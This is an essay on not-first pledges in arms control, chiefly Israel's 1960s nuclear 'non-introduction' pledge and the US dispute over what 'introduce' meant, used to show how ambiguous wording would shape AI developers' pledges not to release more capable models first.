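# Not-first-to-introduce pledges in arms control as precedents for AI restraint

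## What a not-first pledge promises and what it leaves open

A not-first pledge is a promise not to take a specified step unless someone else has already taken it. Governments have made such pledges mainly in arms control. Israeli leaders have said since the 1960s that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and Russia has said since 2004 that it will not be the first to place weapons in outer space. Both governments have repeated these one-sentence promises for decades, but neither promise makes clear what would count as breaking it.

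Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) could make the same kind of promise. A developer that fears a race towards ever more powerful systems, but will not stop unless its rivals do, might pledge not to be the first to release a model more capable than those already available. How much this would restrain the developer depends partly on the wording of the pledge.

### The form and its four items

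A not-first pledge has the general form "A will not do X in domain D unless another party has done X," where X is the trigger. Let *t*(A) be the date on which A first does X in D, and let S be the set of other parties whose acts count. A keeps the pledge if it never does X, or if some party B in S did X earlier, so that *t*(B) < *t*(A).

The restraint therefore ends permanently once any member of S does X, even if that act had nothing to do with A. If a member of S did X before A made the pledge, the pledge never restrained A. But if every party able to do X makes the pledge and keeps it, nobody does X, because the first party to do it would break its pledge. In theory, a universal not-first pledge prevents as much as a ban. This assumes that all the parties mean the same thing by X, in the same domain, so the wording has to specify the act, the object, the domain and whose acts count.

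What a not-first pledge forbids depends on the meaning of its verb. A state that builds a bomb and stores it in a bunker has "introduced" it if the word means possessing, but not if it means testing or announcing. AI law has a similar problem with "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included a developer's own use of its system. A company that promised not to be the first to "deploy" a stronger model might therefore be bound months earlier in the model's life than one that promised not to be the first to "release" it.

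The object of a pledge is the thing acted on. The UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025), the latest in a yearly series of resolutions, encourages states to consider a "political commitment" not to be the first to place weapons in space. It also supports an international initiative that covers "weapons of any kind", but it defines neither "weapon" nor "place". A satellite that can grip another satellite could repair it or wreck it. Launching one breaks the pledge if a weapon is anything able to do damage, but may not if a weapon has to be built for that purpose.

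Russia's concept paper *No First Placement (NFP) of Weapons in Outer Space* defends leaving "weapons" undefined. It argues that a political commitment, unlike a treaty, needs no definition, and that even the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction from space without defining them. States that want a definition may borrow one from the draft treaty proposed by Russia and China, or write their own. The comparison with the 1967 treaty is weaker than it looks, because that treaty at least names nuclear weapons, its central case, while the pledge refers only to "weapons of any kind". Letting states write their own definitions also means that two states can use the same words to make different promises.

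A pledge's domain is the place or field in which the act counts. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security research institute, quotes three versions of Israel's pledge in Arms Control Wonk's *An Introduction to Non-introduction* (2009): "the region" in 1963, "the Arab-Israel area" in 1965 and "our region" in 1966. An Iranian bomb would be in "the region" on any ordinary understanding, but it is much less clear that it would be in "the Arab-Israel area". The choice of phrase could therefore decide whether such a bomb released Israel from its pledge.

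The term that pledgers most easily forget to state is whose acts would release them from the pledge. "Another party" can mean a named rival, the other states of a region, or anyone at all. If it means anyone, an outside power releases every pledger in the region by sailing a nuclear-armed ship into it. An AI developer would have to say whether it means two or three leading competitors or every laboratory in the world, including those that publish their models for download.

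A broad reading of the act, the object or the domain restricts more of the pledger's own conduct, but it also lets more of other parties' conduct count as going first, which frees the pledger sooner. A broad reading of whose acts count frees the pledger sooner without restricting it further. A pledger may therefore be tempted to read the trigger narrowly for itself and broadly for others, which is harder to defend if the terms are defined in writing.

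### What a kept pledge still allows

A not-first pledge bars a party from being the first to take a step, but not from preparing to take it. A state may still design and build a space weapon and keep it ready to launch. A developer may still train and test a stronger model and have it ready to release as soon as a rival releases one. Once another party has taken the step, the pledger may follow immediately and on any scale.

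Critics of Russia's initiative have objected that it lets states prepare to place weapons second or third, and might even encourage them to develop such weapons in advance so that they can react. Russia's *No First Placement* paper answers that once all nations have made the commitment in good faith, none will place weapons second or third, so none will have a reason to develop them. This argument from the earliest actor is valid if everyone capable has joined and everyone believes the others. But Russia itself describes the United States and its allies as staunch opponents of the initiative. While a capable party stays outside, those inside have good reason to prepare in case it goes first, and an observer has little evidence for distinguishing such preparation from an intention to go first. Preparation also lets a pledger follow the first placement sooner, so a well-prepared one gives up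 little by waiting.

Several other promises resemble a not-first-to-introduce pledge. A no-first-use pledge restricts only the use of a weapon in a conflict, so a state can still own and deploy it. Krepon cites India and China as states with this policy for their nuclear arms. A moratorium is a halt that a party declares for itself and can lift at will, whatever others do. The United States, Britain and France observe one on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. A ban forbids a step regardless of whether others have already taken it, as the Outer Space Treaty does for nuclear weapons in space.

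A recent proposal for AI fits none of these descriptions exactly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits on measured capability. According to a summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Permission to proceed would thus depend on the developer's own progress in oversight, whereas under a not-first pledge it depends only on whether a rival has already taken the step, which may be no safer than before.

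### Ambiguity, vagueness and secrecy

Deliberate ambiguity is wording that drafters leave unclear on purpose so that parties can accept it while reading it differently. Pehar (2005), in *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, stresses that the possible meanings must be incompatible. For example, "The spy put out the torch" can mean that the spy displayed it or extinguished it. In a treaty, each party settles on a different meaning and hopes that the clause contains enough to satisfy it. Diplomats often call this constructive ambiguity. CIE's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* explains that it typically lets the parties reach agreement without giving up their contradictory positions.

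The standard example of deliberate ambiguity is Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The English text calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which need not mean all of them, while the French text speaks of *the* occupied territories. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, treats the mismatch as intentional, citing an account in which some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French. He gives several reasons for choosing such language, including that it lets a side that is losing a point soften the loss, and lets two sides in stalemate both claim victory at home and keep their positions for the next round. His main case is Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which all fifteen Council members supported in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. Four months later the United States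 and Britain invaded Iraq and said that the resolution authorised it, which France and Russia disputed.

Ambiguous wording can produce a text where none was otherwise available, but it can also postpone a dispute to a worse time. Pehar collects criticisms of it. Fred Charles Iklé, who wrote on negotiation, warned that a party may deliberately violate an unclear agreement and then pretend to have understood it differently. The psychologist Herbert Kelman thought that the ambiguities of the 1993 Oslo declaration between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization favoured the stronger side, which was better placed to resolve them its own way. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* is harsher about Oslo, concluding that disputes over interpretation led to endless delays and renegotiation, and that some signed agreements were never carried out.

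All of this evidence comes from negotiated texts, where each side usually knows how the other interprets the wording. Not-first pledges are often unilateral, so the party making one chooses the words alone and may never disclose how it interprets them. Other governments can then interpret the pledge however suits them, or choose not to ask what it means.

Byers regards some accidental vagueness as almost inevitable when delegates settle complicated matters under time pressure. Readers often can't tell from the wording alone whether a gap was deliberate, but the parties' response to a request for clarification may show it. Drafters can usually fix an oversight easily, but they will resist filling a gap they left on purpose, because that would reopen the dispute they were avoiding.

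Secrecy can make a pledge impossible to check even when its wording is clear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Outsiders would have no means of checking even a precisely worded promise not to be the first to *use* a stronger model in-house. If the wording is ambiguous, everyone may watch the event happen and still disagree about what to call it. A pledger can combine secrecy and ambiguity, as Israel does when it neither confirms nor denies having the weapons that it promises not to "introduce".

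### Frontier, index and release

A not-first pledge for AI needs a defined object and a defined act, and the industry uses loose terms for both. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by capability, sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and notes that the boundary moves as technology advances. That definition is adequate for a survey, but a pledge has to define the frontier as the highest level of capability reached so far, by a stated measure and among a stated set of models.

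One possible measure is a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many standard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model. Another is pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. A developer that had promised not to pass GPT-4o's level could therefore have released o3 without breaking its promise if the level was set by pretraining loss, but not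 if it was set by capability score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found capabilities so uneven from task to task that any single metric, including an index, is a doubtful summary.

As for the act, the same panel describes the stages of a model's life. Developers pre-train a base model for weeks or months, then refine it in post-training, repeatedly adjusting and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. They combine the finished model with other software, such as filters and a chat interface, and put it to use. Internal use stays within the company, while a release makes the model available outside it, either to selected users (a limited release) or to everyone (a general release). The developer may offer access to a released model over the internet or let people download it.

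The stages overlap, and the gaps between them vary. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated May 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its late-stage training, so even the end of training does not give a clear date. Some models may never leave the company. According to a Chinese-language article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three unreleased internal models dating from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the best model it had released. The first company to have a capability may therefore not be the first to release it. Outsiders can usually date only the release because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, governments and the public generally cannot see internal use.

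Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have each published the same pledge: "We will not be the first to release a model that scores above 150 on the index." They accept the same index and testers, and no other company is close to that score. On 10 April, Birch gives forty corporate customers a model that scores 158. On 2 May, Alder puts a model that scores 157 on public sale. Birch opens its model to the public in June.

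Alder takes "release" to mean any access outside the developer, so in its view Birch went first in April and Alder was free to follow. Birch takes it to mean availability to everyone, so in its view the April customers were only helping with a trial and Alder broke the pledge in May. Each company has kept the pledge by its own definition and can accuse the other of breaking it, and the public can buy two models above the threshold that both companies had promised not to cross first. If internal use also counted, who went first would depend on dates that only Alder and Birch know.

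## Israel's pledge from 1963 to 1968 and the dispute over the word "introduce"

Israel and the United States disagreed about the meaning of "introduce". Israeli leaders used the word in a promise to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, but officials of the two countries did not compare their definitions until more than five years later. By then the United States was negotiating to sell Israel fifty combat jets, and Israel had probably had nuclear devices for about eighteen months.

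### An answer improvised for Kennedy

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American intelligence did not identify it until December 1960, when Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion confirmed that it existed and insisted that its purpose was peaceful. *Israel and the Evolution of U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* (Cohen, 1998) describes how President Kennedy, who feared that there would be fifteen or more nuclear powers by the 1970s, pressed Ben-Gurion to let American scientists see the site. Two visited in May 1961 and reported that the unfinished reactor looked peaceful. The CIA thought that a one-day visit under strict Israeli escort was inadequate for detecting secret work.

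In late March 1963 Kennedy discussed Israel's nuclear programme with the director of the CIA and ordered his officials to improve their intelligence on it and look for ways to curb it. On 2 April Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defence minister and the chief executive of the nuclear project, was visiting one of Kennedy's advisers at the White House when Kennedy invited both men into the Oval Office. Peres expected a brief introduction, but Kennedy questioned him for half an hour about Israel's security and then asked what Peres could tell him about its nuclear effort. According to the Israeli minutes in *Miscellaneous Hebrew Documents*, the National Security Archive's selection of declassified records, Peres replied that "we will not introduce nuclear weapons to the region" and added that "certainly we will not be the first".

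The first half of that answer is an unconditional promise, while the second rules out only being the first to introduce nuclear weapons. Strictly, the second half adds nothing, since a state that never introduces them cannot be the first to do so. But its inclusion hints that the first half may not be as absolute as it sounds. The versions that Israel gave in 1965, 1966 and 1968 kept only the "not first" promise.

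Peres later said that he had made the answer up on the spot. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, quotes Peres's 1991 recollection that he had not wanted "to lie to the President" but could not answer the question straight. He could not give away state secrets or contradict what Ben-Gurion had already told Kennedy. The reply made other Israeli leaders uncomfortable. It may have been less original than Peres remembered, because according to one Israeli source, Ben-Gurion used similarly vague language in closed meetings in Israel, including one with newspaper editors at about that time.

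Some of Peres's colleagues wanted to be more open. In June 1963 Golda Meir, the foreign minister, told her senior staff that she had always favoured telling the Americans the truth and explaining the reasons for it. She argued that Israel could not bargain with Dimona while denying that there was anything to bargain over. In September Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion as prime minister, wondered aloud whether to tell Kennedy that Israel had a separation plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. He suggested that Israel might leave the plant idle for some months or years if the Americans provided "another form of deterrence". Moshe Dayan, then a cabinet minister, did not want to discuss substitutes for Dimona. Unlike the formula Peres had improvised, Eshkol's idea would have given Washington a definite activity to watch, well before Israel had a finished weapon.

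### The memorandum of 1965

The formula became a written commitment as part of a bargain over conventional arms. Early in 1965 the United States wanted to sell weapons to Jordan, partly to keep Soviet weapons out of the country, and did not want Israel to obstruct the sale. Israel wanted American arms too. Johnson sent Averell Harriman, an ambassador at large, and Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff to negotiate with Eshkol.

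In the resulting memorandum of understanding, the United States reaffirmed its concern for Israel's security, "independence and integrity". It also agreed to help Israel obtain tanks and 24 combat planes, which did not have to be American. Israel acquiesced in the sale to Jordan and promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area.

Komer (1965), who negotiated the deal, told Johnson in *Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff* that the essential gain was Israel's agreement to "sit still on Jordan arms". He had also warned the Israelis that Washington would oppose their going nuclear, and had obtained a written promise on that subject as a "bonus", "for what promises are worth". Cohen describes the deal as American weapons in exchange for the nuclear pledge, but Komer's memorandum is the better evidence of what the Americans thought they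 were gaining that week.

One aim of the mission was to persuade Israel to put Dimona under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would have made the pledge checkable and replaced the informal American visits. Israel refused, and when Johnson asked again by letter later that year, Eshkol did not reply. The visits continued, but Israel strictly controlled how the Americans conducted them. Cohen writes that American officials valued Eshkol's promise but knew that it was "a very lean one", since Israel had made it unilaterally and could change it at a moment's notice.

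Sources disagree about the date of the memorandum. Krepon gives 10 March 1965, as does the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Israel Sign MOU Marking Start of Strategic Alliance*. An editor's note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from November 1968 gives 11 March. The American letter that closed the jet sale, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1968), gives 10 May. May is impossible because Komer sent his final cable about the agreement on 11 March and told Johnson on 13 March that it was finished. "May" in the letter is probably a slip for "March", which makes 10 March the most likely date.

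### Keeping Egypt uncertain

Eshkol did not want the pledge to be too reassuring. Johnson wanted to tell President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt that American visitors had found no weapons work at Dimona, because he thought this would help keep the peace. According to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*, Eshkol objected because he wanted to keep Nasser guessing. A National Security Archive cable of March 1964 reports his formal reply that, after much thought, he still considered it desirable that Nasser not be completely reassured.

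In February 1966 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, complained to Abba Eban, Israel's new foreign minister, that the ambiguity Israel meant for Egypt was leaving the United States uncertain too. The United States was supplying arms to Israel and vouching for Israel's intentions to Arab governments, so it needed to know more than Eshkol wanted Nasser to know.

On 18 May 1966 Eshkol told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Israel had no atomic weapons and pledged that it would not be the first to introduce them. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported the speech as a reply to Nasser, who had threatened to start a preventive war or develop nuclear arms "because Israel does". Eshkol said that nuclear weapons "do not exist in our region" and proposed mutually supervised limits on arms in the Middle East.

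In the same speech, according to JTA, Eshkol complained that Egypt had been the first to introduce every type of modern weapon and had forced Israel to follow. If the agency's paraphrase is accurate, he was using "introduce" in its everyday sense, in which a state introduces a tank or a bomber by acquiring it, whether or not it announces the acquisition. A listener in 1966 could reasonably have applied that sense to the nuclear pledge, particularly as Eshkol had just said that Israel had no nuclear weapons.

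### Fifty Phantoms and four conditions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, required a much clearer promise from signatories without nuclear weapons, which undertook not to make or acquire them. Israel did not want to sign. It was also seeking fifty F-4 Phantoms, advanced American combat jets, and in October the Johnson administration announced that it would negotiate the sale.

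American officials had some reason to think that the older pledge already meant non-possession. In September Yigal Allon, Israel's deputy prime minister, assured Rusk that Israel had no nuclear weapons and repeated that it would not be the first to introduce them. The commentary in the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* notes that Allon appeared to equate the two statements. He also thought Israel would sign the treaty "sooner or later".

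Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defence who soon took charge of the negotiations, wanted firmer terms. In late October he urged Clark Clifford, the secretary of defence, to make the sale depend on four written commitments (*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (Warnke)*). Without American knowledge or consent, Israel would not test or deploy its strategic missiles, and would not manufacture or acquire more of them or any nuclear weapons. It would allow inspections of specified sites twice a year and provide full information on any programme aimed at a nuclear capability. It would also sign and ratify the NPT.

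Warnke based these demands on American security. He argued that a nuclear missile would be of no value to Israel unless its Arab neighbours knew about it. Once they knew, Egypt and perhaps others would probably ask for Soviet nuclear missiles, stationed on their soil under Soviet control. Most of the world would hold the United States responsible, because the sale of Phantoms would make the United States virtually Israel's only major arms supplier. If Israel struck first in a war and the Soviet Union destroyed it in return, Warnke reasoned, the United States could either retaliate and risk a general nuclear war or do nothing and lose its allies' confidence.

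Warnke's counterpart was Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, who had been its military chief of staff during the 1967 war. On 4 November Warnke told him that the Phantom sale was far more serious than that of the 48 Skyhawk attack aircraft Israel had bought in 1966. The next day he gave Rabin a draft memorandum setting out his conditions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session records Rabin's personal reaction that it would be a pity to put all this on paper "just for 50 Phantoms". Warnke replied that more than fifty aircraft was at stake, since the sale would make the United States one of Israel's principal suppliers and tie American security more closely to the region.

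Rabin returned on 8 November with his government's answer. Reading from a prepared paper, he said Israel had come to buy aircraft, not "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel". He instead offered assurances that Israel would not use American-supplied planes to carry nuclear weapons and would repeat its pledge not to be the first to introduce such weapons.

Rabin particularly disliked the demand for inspections. He explained that Israel had been careful to call the American trips to Dimona "visits" because a visitor is a guest. Warnke offered to change "inspection" to "visit" in the draft. Rabin answered that the two countries already had an agreement on visits, and Warnke pointed out that it covered only Dimona, not the sites where Israel was producing missiles. Changing the word would not have settled the dispute, because Israel objected to letting Americans into those sites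 under any name.

After this session, Israeli representatives appealed to the White House. Within days, at the White House's request, Clifford told Warnke to stop pressing for the memorandum.

### Possession, or a test and a declaration

Warnke could no longer expect new commitments, so on 12 November he tried to find out what the existing one meant. Rabin had no instructions on this point and gave his personal view that a nuclear weapon had to have been tested, since no military could count on an untested product as a deployable weapon. Warnke objected that the United States had dropped an untested type of bomb on Hiroshima. He proposed that physical possession should count as introduction, and Rabin rejected this.

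Warnke then said that, in Rabin's view, "an unadvertised, untested nuclear device is not a nuclear weapon". Rabin replied, "Yes, that is correct."

The dispute began over the word "introduce", but Rabin's answer depended just as much on the meaning of "nuclear weapon". If an untested and undeclared device is not a nuclear weapon, Israel could build one and keep it ready without introducing a weapon. Under Warnke's reading, it could not, because a state that possesses a bomb has already introduced it, even if no one else knows.

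Rabin's definition made some sense as an account of deterrence, because a bomb cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Warnke had made nearly the same point to Clifford two weeks earlier. But a secret bomb can still destroy a city, as the Hiroshima example showed. Warnke was partly worried about what Israel might do in a losing war, and secrecy would not make a device any less dangerous then. Warnke's definition therefore suited the American purpose better, but the United States could not apply it without seeing inside Israel's facilities, which Rabin had just refused to allow.

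Writers on the talks describe Rabin's criterion slightly differently. Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, write that for him a state had to both test nuclear weapons and publicly declare them before it had introduced them. Krepon presents him as offering two separate restraints, no testing and no public declaration. A secret test would break the pledge if either act counts as introduction, but not if both are required. Rabin's agreement about the "unadvertised, untested" device fits both versions, because the device had been neither tested nor declared.

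*Israel crosses the threshold* reports that Warnke said years later that Rabin's interpretation had made him realise Israel already had the bomb. The CIA had believed for some time that Israel had the means to make nuclear weapons, but that information had not reached Warnke, or apparently Rusk. Warnke had grounds for his inference, because an ambassador with no device to protect would have had little reason to insist that an untested one did not count.

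### One sentence in two letters

When the Israelis and Americans met again on 22 November, the Israelis still objected to the wording of the draft memorandum. The two sides agreed to drop the joint political document and exchange letters instead. Each government could then state its own position without accepting the other's definitions, whereas a joint text would have required both to endorse all of it.

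In his letter, which carried the same date, Rabin repeated that Israel would not become "the first power in the Middle East" to introduce nuclear weapons, and promised not to use American-supplied aircraft to carry them. Warnke replied on 27 November and agreed to sell the fifty Phantoms. He quoted Rabin's sentence in full, accepted its assurances, and then added that the United States would regard "the physical possession and control of nuclear arms by a Middle Eastern power" as introduction.

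Rabin noticed that this might make it look as if Israel had agreed to the definition, so he telephoned Warnke to say that it had not. Warnke assured him that he understood the Israeli position and was ready to change the last sentence of his letter to prevent any misunderstanding. Israel got its aircraft without accepting the American definition, which Washington kept on file. Each government had a signed copy of the same promise and knew that the other read it differently.

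The 1968 wording also differed from that of 1965 on whose acts would count. The earlier pledge did not specify this, but the new sentence referred to the first power "in the Middle East", and Warnke's definition referred to possession and control by "a Middle Eastern power". Soviet missiles in Egypt under Soviet control, which Warnke had predicted to Clifford, would not have met that definition. Neither letter mentions this case, but on the American reading Israel would have remained bound by its pledge while an outside power aimed nuclear missiles at it from Egypt.

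### What the right to cancel was worth

The exchange did contain a sanction. In his letter, Rabin acknowledged that the United States reserved the right to cancel all or part of the sale at any time before delivery in "unusual and compelling circumstances". Warnke had stressed this provision on 8 November, telling Rabin that it would apply if Israel went ahead with its missile and nuclear programmes. He said their quarrel over assurances was therefore largely about "mere words and not substance".

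Warnke's letter, as published, says that such circumstances would exist if Israel acted inconsistently with "your policy and agreement as set forth in your letter". That phrase refers to Rabin's letter, which left "introduce" undefined, rather than to the American definition in the preceding paragraph of Warnke's letter. Washington could cancel without Israel's permission, but if it did so because Israel possessed an untested device, Israel could reply that it had done nothing contrary to its stated policy.

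The right was also short-lived, because it applied only to aircraft that the United States had not yet delivered. In July 1969 Rabin asked for deliveries to begin in August, a month early, which implies that the first Phantoms were due in September. The United States could therefore withhold the whole order for only about ten months, and its leverage would shrink with each plane delivered.

Above all, the sanction depended on a president willing to use it. According to the National Security Archive's account of the 1968 talks, Johnson learned from the CIA that summer that Israel had crossed the nuclear threshold, and he let the sale go through. Warnke had conceded to Rabin that he could not speak for the next administration, which took office under Richard Nixon in January 1969. Senior officials soon asked Nixon whether he would imply a threat to withhold the Phantoms unless Israel accepted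 that introduction meant possession, and whether he would carry it out if necessary. Cohen and Burr report that by mid-July he was "leery" of using the jets this way. When American officials put the question to Rabin on 29 July, he gave no answer, and the only pressure they applied was to refuse the early delivery.

Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Middle East, had thought in April that a serious attempt to stop the programme would require open pressure on Israel and cause extraordinary political controversy at home. He expected that using arms deliveries as a half-measure would be futile and probably counterproductive. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) describes Nixon's refusal as fateful for the whole effort, which ended after his understanding with Golda Meir that autumn. The right to cancel gave Washington a legal way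 out of the sale, but it was a very weak means of enforcing the pledge because there was no agreed test for using it and no president wanted to use it.

### The devices of 1967

Later accounts suggest that Israel had introduced nuclear weapons, by Warnke's definition, well before he gave it. In February 1967 some American intelligence reports indicated that Israel had made enough bomb components to complete a weapon in six to eight weeks. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1967) shows that the State Department's Near East bureau treated these reports cautiously until it had a fuller assessment.

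Three months later Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. During the crisis, according to Cohen, Israel "improvised and made operational two nuclear devices". The Arms Control Association's *Crossing the Threshold* calls this a crash initiative by leaders who until then had been unsure what they wanted from the programme and worried about the world's reaction. The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six Day War* (2017) presents testimonies that support the account and describe the devices as rudimentary.

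Israel has never confirmed any of this, and much of the evidence comes from interviews given decades later, many of them to Cohen. The intelligence reports from February at least make the timing plausible. If the accounts are right, Eshkol was telling the truth in May 1966 when he said that Israel had no atomic weapons. Allon's assurance to Rusk in September 1968 is harder to defend, because it was true only if an untested, undeclared device did not count as a weapon, and nothing suggests that Allon explained this to Rusk.

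By the American definition, Israel broke its pledge in late May 1967, so the pledge was already broken when Rabin reaffirmed it in November 1968. By Rabin's definition, Israel had kept it, since it had neither tested nor announced a weapon. In 1969 Sisco thought that Israel might keep every component of a weapon at hand and leave out only the final assembly and testing. The American definition was based on possession, but Warnke did not say in his letter whether a state "possesses" a bomb it has chosen not to assemble.

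Fox News' *US think tank Israel had plan to use atomic bomb in 1967* summarises interviews that Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired brigadier general, gave Cohen in 1999. In 1967 Yaakov was the main link between the Israeli army and the defence industries, including the nuclear project. He described a plan from that year, named after Samson, to fly an improvised nuclear device into Sinai by helicopter. If Israel faced destruction, the device would be exploded on the prime minister's order, in the hope of frightening the Arab armies into stopping. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo*, however, the idea lasted only 24 hours and never became feasible. Israel won the war in six days without using the device. If Eshkol had given the order, the explosion would have been both a test and a public declaration, and Israel would have broken its pledge by Rabin's definition as well as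 Warnke's.

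## Israel's pledge since the 1969 understanding with the United States

Warnke kept pressing the issue after his exchange of letters with Rabin. He stayed at the Pentagon for the first weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, and in a memorandum on 15 February 1969 he urged Melvin Laird, the new secretary of defence, to make "another serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to halt Israel's work on nuclear weapons and strategic missiles. Burr and Cohen (2014), who edited the declassified American records, think the memorandum did much to bring about that spring's policy review. By November the White House had accepted a new Israeli definition of "introduce" that still did not mention possession.

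### The review of 1969

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review on 11 April in National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). From the start, he treated Arab knowledge of an Israeli bomb as a separate problem from the bomb itself, asking for American options in three situations: the existing one, one in which the United States but not the Arab states knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device, and one in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy nuclear weapons.

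The State and Defense departments finished their joint study at the end of May. It survives in the same declassified file as *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson. The departments had circumstantial evidence that Israel had acquired fissile material and unconfirmed reports that it had begun to build weapons. They doubted that the United States could make Israel give up the ability to build a bomb, because nobody could force it to destroy its designs or erase what its scientists knew. They thought stopping Israel from completing a nuclear explosive would be difficult but possible, since Israel could still keep the option of finishing one at short notice.

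Both departments wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how hard to press it. The State Department thought threatening to cut off conventional arms was contradictory, because a less well-armed Israel would have more reason to finish its nuclear weapons. It also expected Israel to doubt the threat, since Washington would find it hard to deny weapons to a country under commando attack. It preferred to start with persuasion and keep tougher measures in reserve, though it admitted that persuasion had not worked so far.

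The Defense Department replied that Israel's conventional superiority was complete and would last for at least a year, so the United States could withhold aircraft for a while without endangering Israel. It added that Israeli officers would not want to lose their best supplier. The department put the chance of getting the assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. It also wanted Israel to stop producing the Jericho, a ballistic missile with a range of about 300 miles. The Jericho was too expensive to be worth using with ordinary explosives, so other countries would assume that it carried a nuclear warhead whether or not one existed. The State Department thought that adding missiles to the demands would make the nuclear assurances harder to get.

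The Defense Department now also wanted Israel to promise not to possess the explosive components of nuclear weapons, which would have closed the gap that Warnke's letter had left over unassembled bombs.

### Kissinger's case for secrecy

Some senior officials were prepared to accept less. David Packard, Laird's deputy, suggested at a meeting on 26 June that the United States could tolerate a secret Israeli research programme if Israel signed the NPT and gave assurances about not deploying weapons. But he warned Laird on 14 July that if Washington did not press for those terms, it would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel" and leaving matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands.

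Kissinger was moving towards a different objective, writing in a memorandum dated 19 July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". According to Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969*, he also warned in the same memorandum that Israel was likelier than nearly any other country to "actually use" its nuclear weapons, because its people's survival was genuinely threatened.

Kissinger made the argument for secrecy in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969). The United States would have liked to prevent Israel from possessing nuclear weapons, but it could not control the Israeli programme, might not want to try, and was perhaps already too late. It might still persuade Israel to keep whatever it had secret. Kissinger thought this would be enough, because the international consequences would begin only when the programme became public.

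According to the May study, if nuclear weapons appeared in Israel, the Arab states would probably leave the NPT and announce programmes of their own, and the Soviet Union might declare that it was aiming missiles at Israel. The study also found that Israel's programme had so far had little effect on attitudes to non-proliferation outside the Near East, because Israeli officials kept saying that they had no nuclear weapons and would not acquire them first.

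Kissinger also listed objections. If Washington delivered the Phantom jets in return for a promise of silence, it would be an accomplice to a policy it could not defend in public. Israel could also let the world know what it had, "indirectly but unmistakably", without breaking any pledge to the United States, because a promise not to announce a weapon does not cover hints, leaks or a missile site left in plain view.

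Secrecy also weakened the threat to withhold the Phantoms. The United States would have had to explain why it was withholding them, and an honest explanation would have made Israel's weapons public.

Burr and Cohen could not tell whether the surviving text was a draft or whether Nixon ever received it. *The Rogers Plan*, a chapter of the State Department's official documentary history, notes that Nixon approved a memorandum of 19 July containing guidance for the coming talks with Rabin. He therefore probably saw some version of the argument.

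### Three questions for Rabin

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July and asked what Israel had concluded about signing the NPT. They sought an assurance that Israel's pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons meant it would not possess them. They also asked Israel not to produce or deploy the Jericho.

Richardson called a nuclear-armed Israel a direct threat to American national security, but Nixon had already decided against using the Phantom jets as leverage. Rabin did not answer the questions. He pointed out instead that American visits to Dimona gave the United States "a close look" at Israel's nuclear work, and Richardson replied that the visits did not remove American concern. When Richardson asked again in late August, Rabin said that the subject was difficult for his government just before an election and would have to wait for Prime Minister Golda Meir's planned visit to Washington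 in September.

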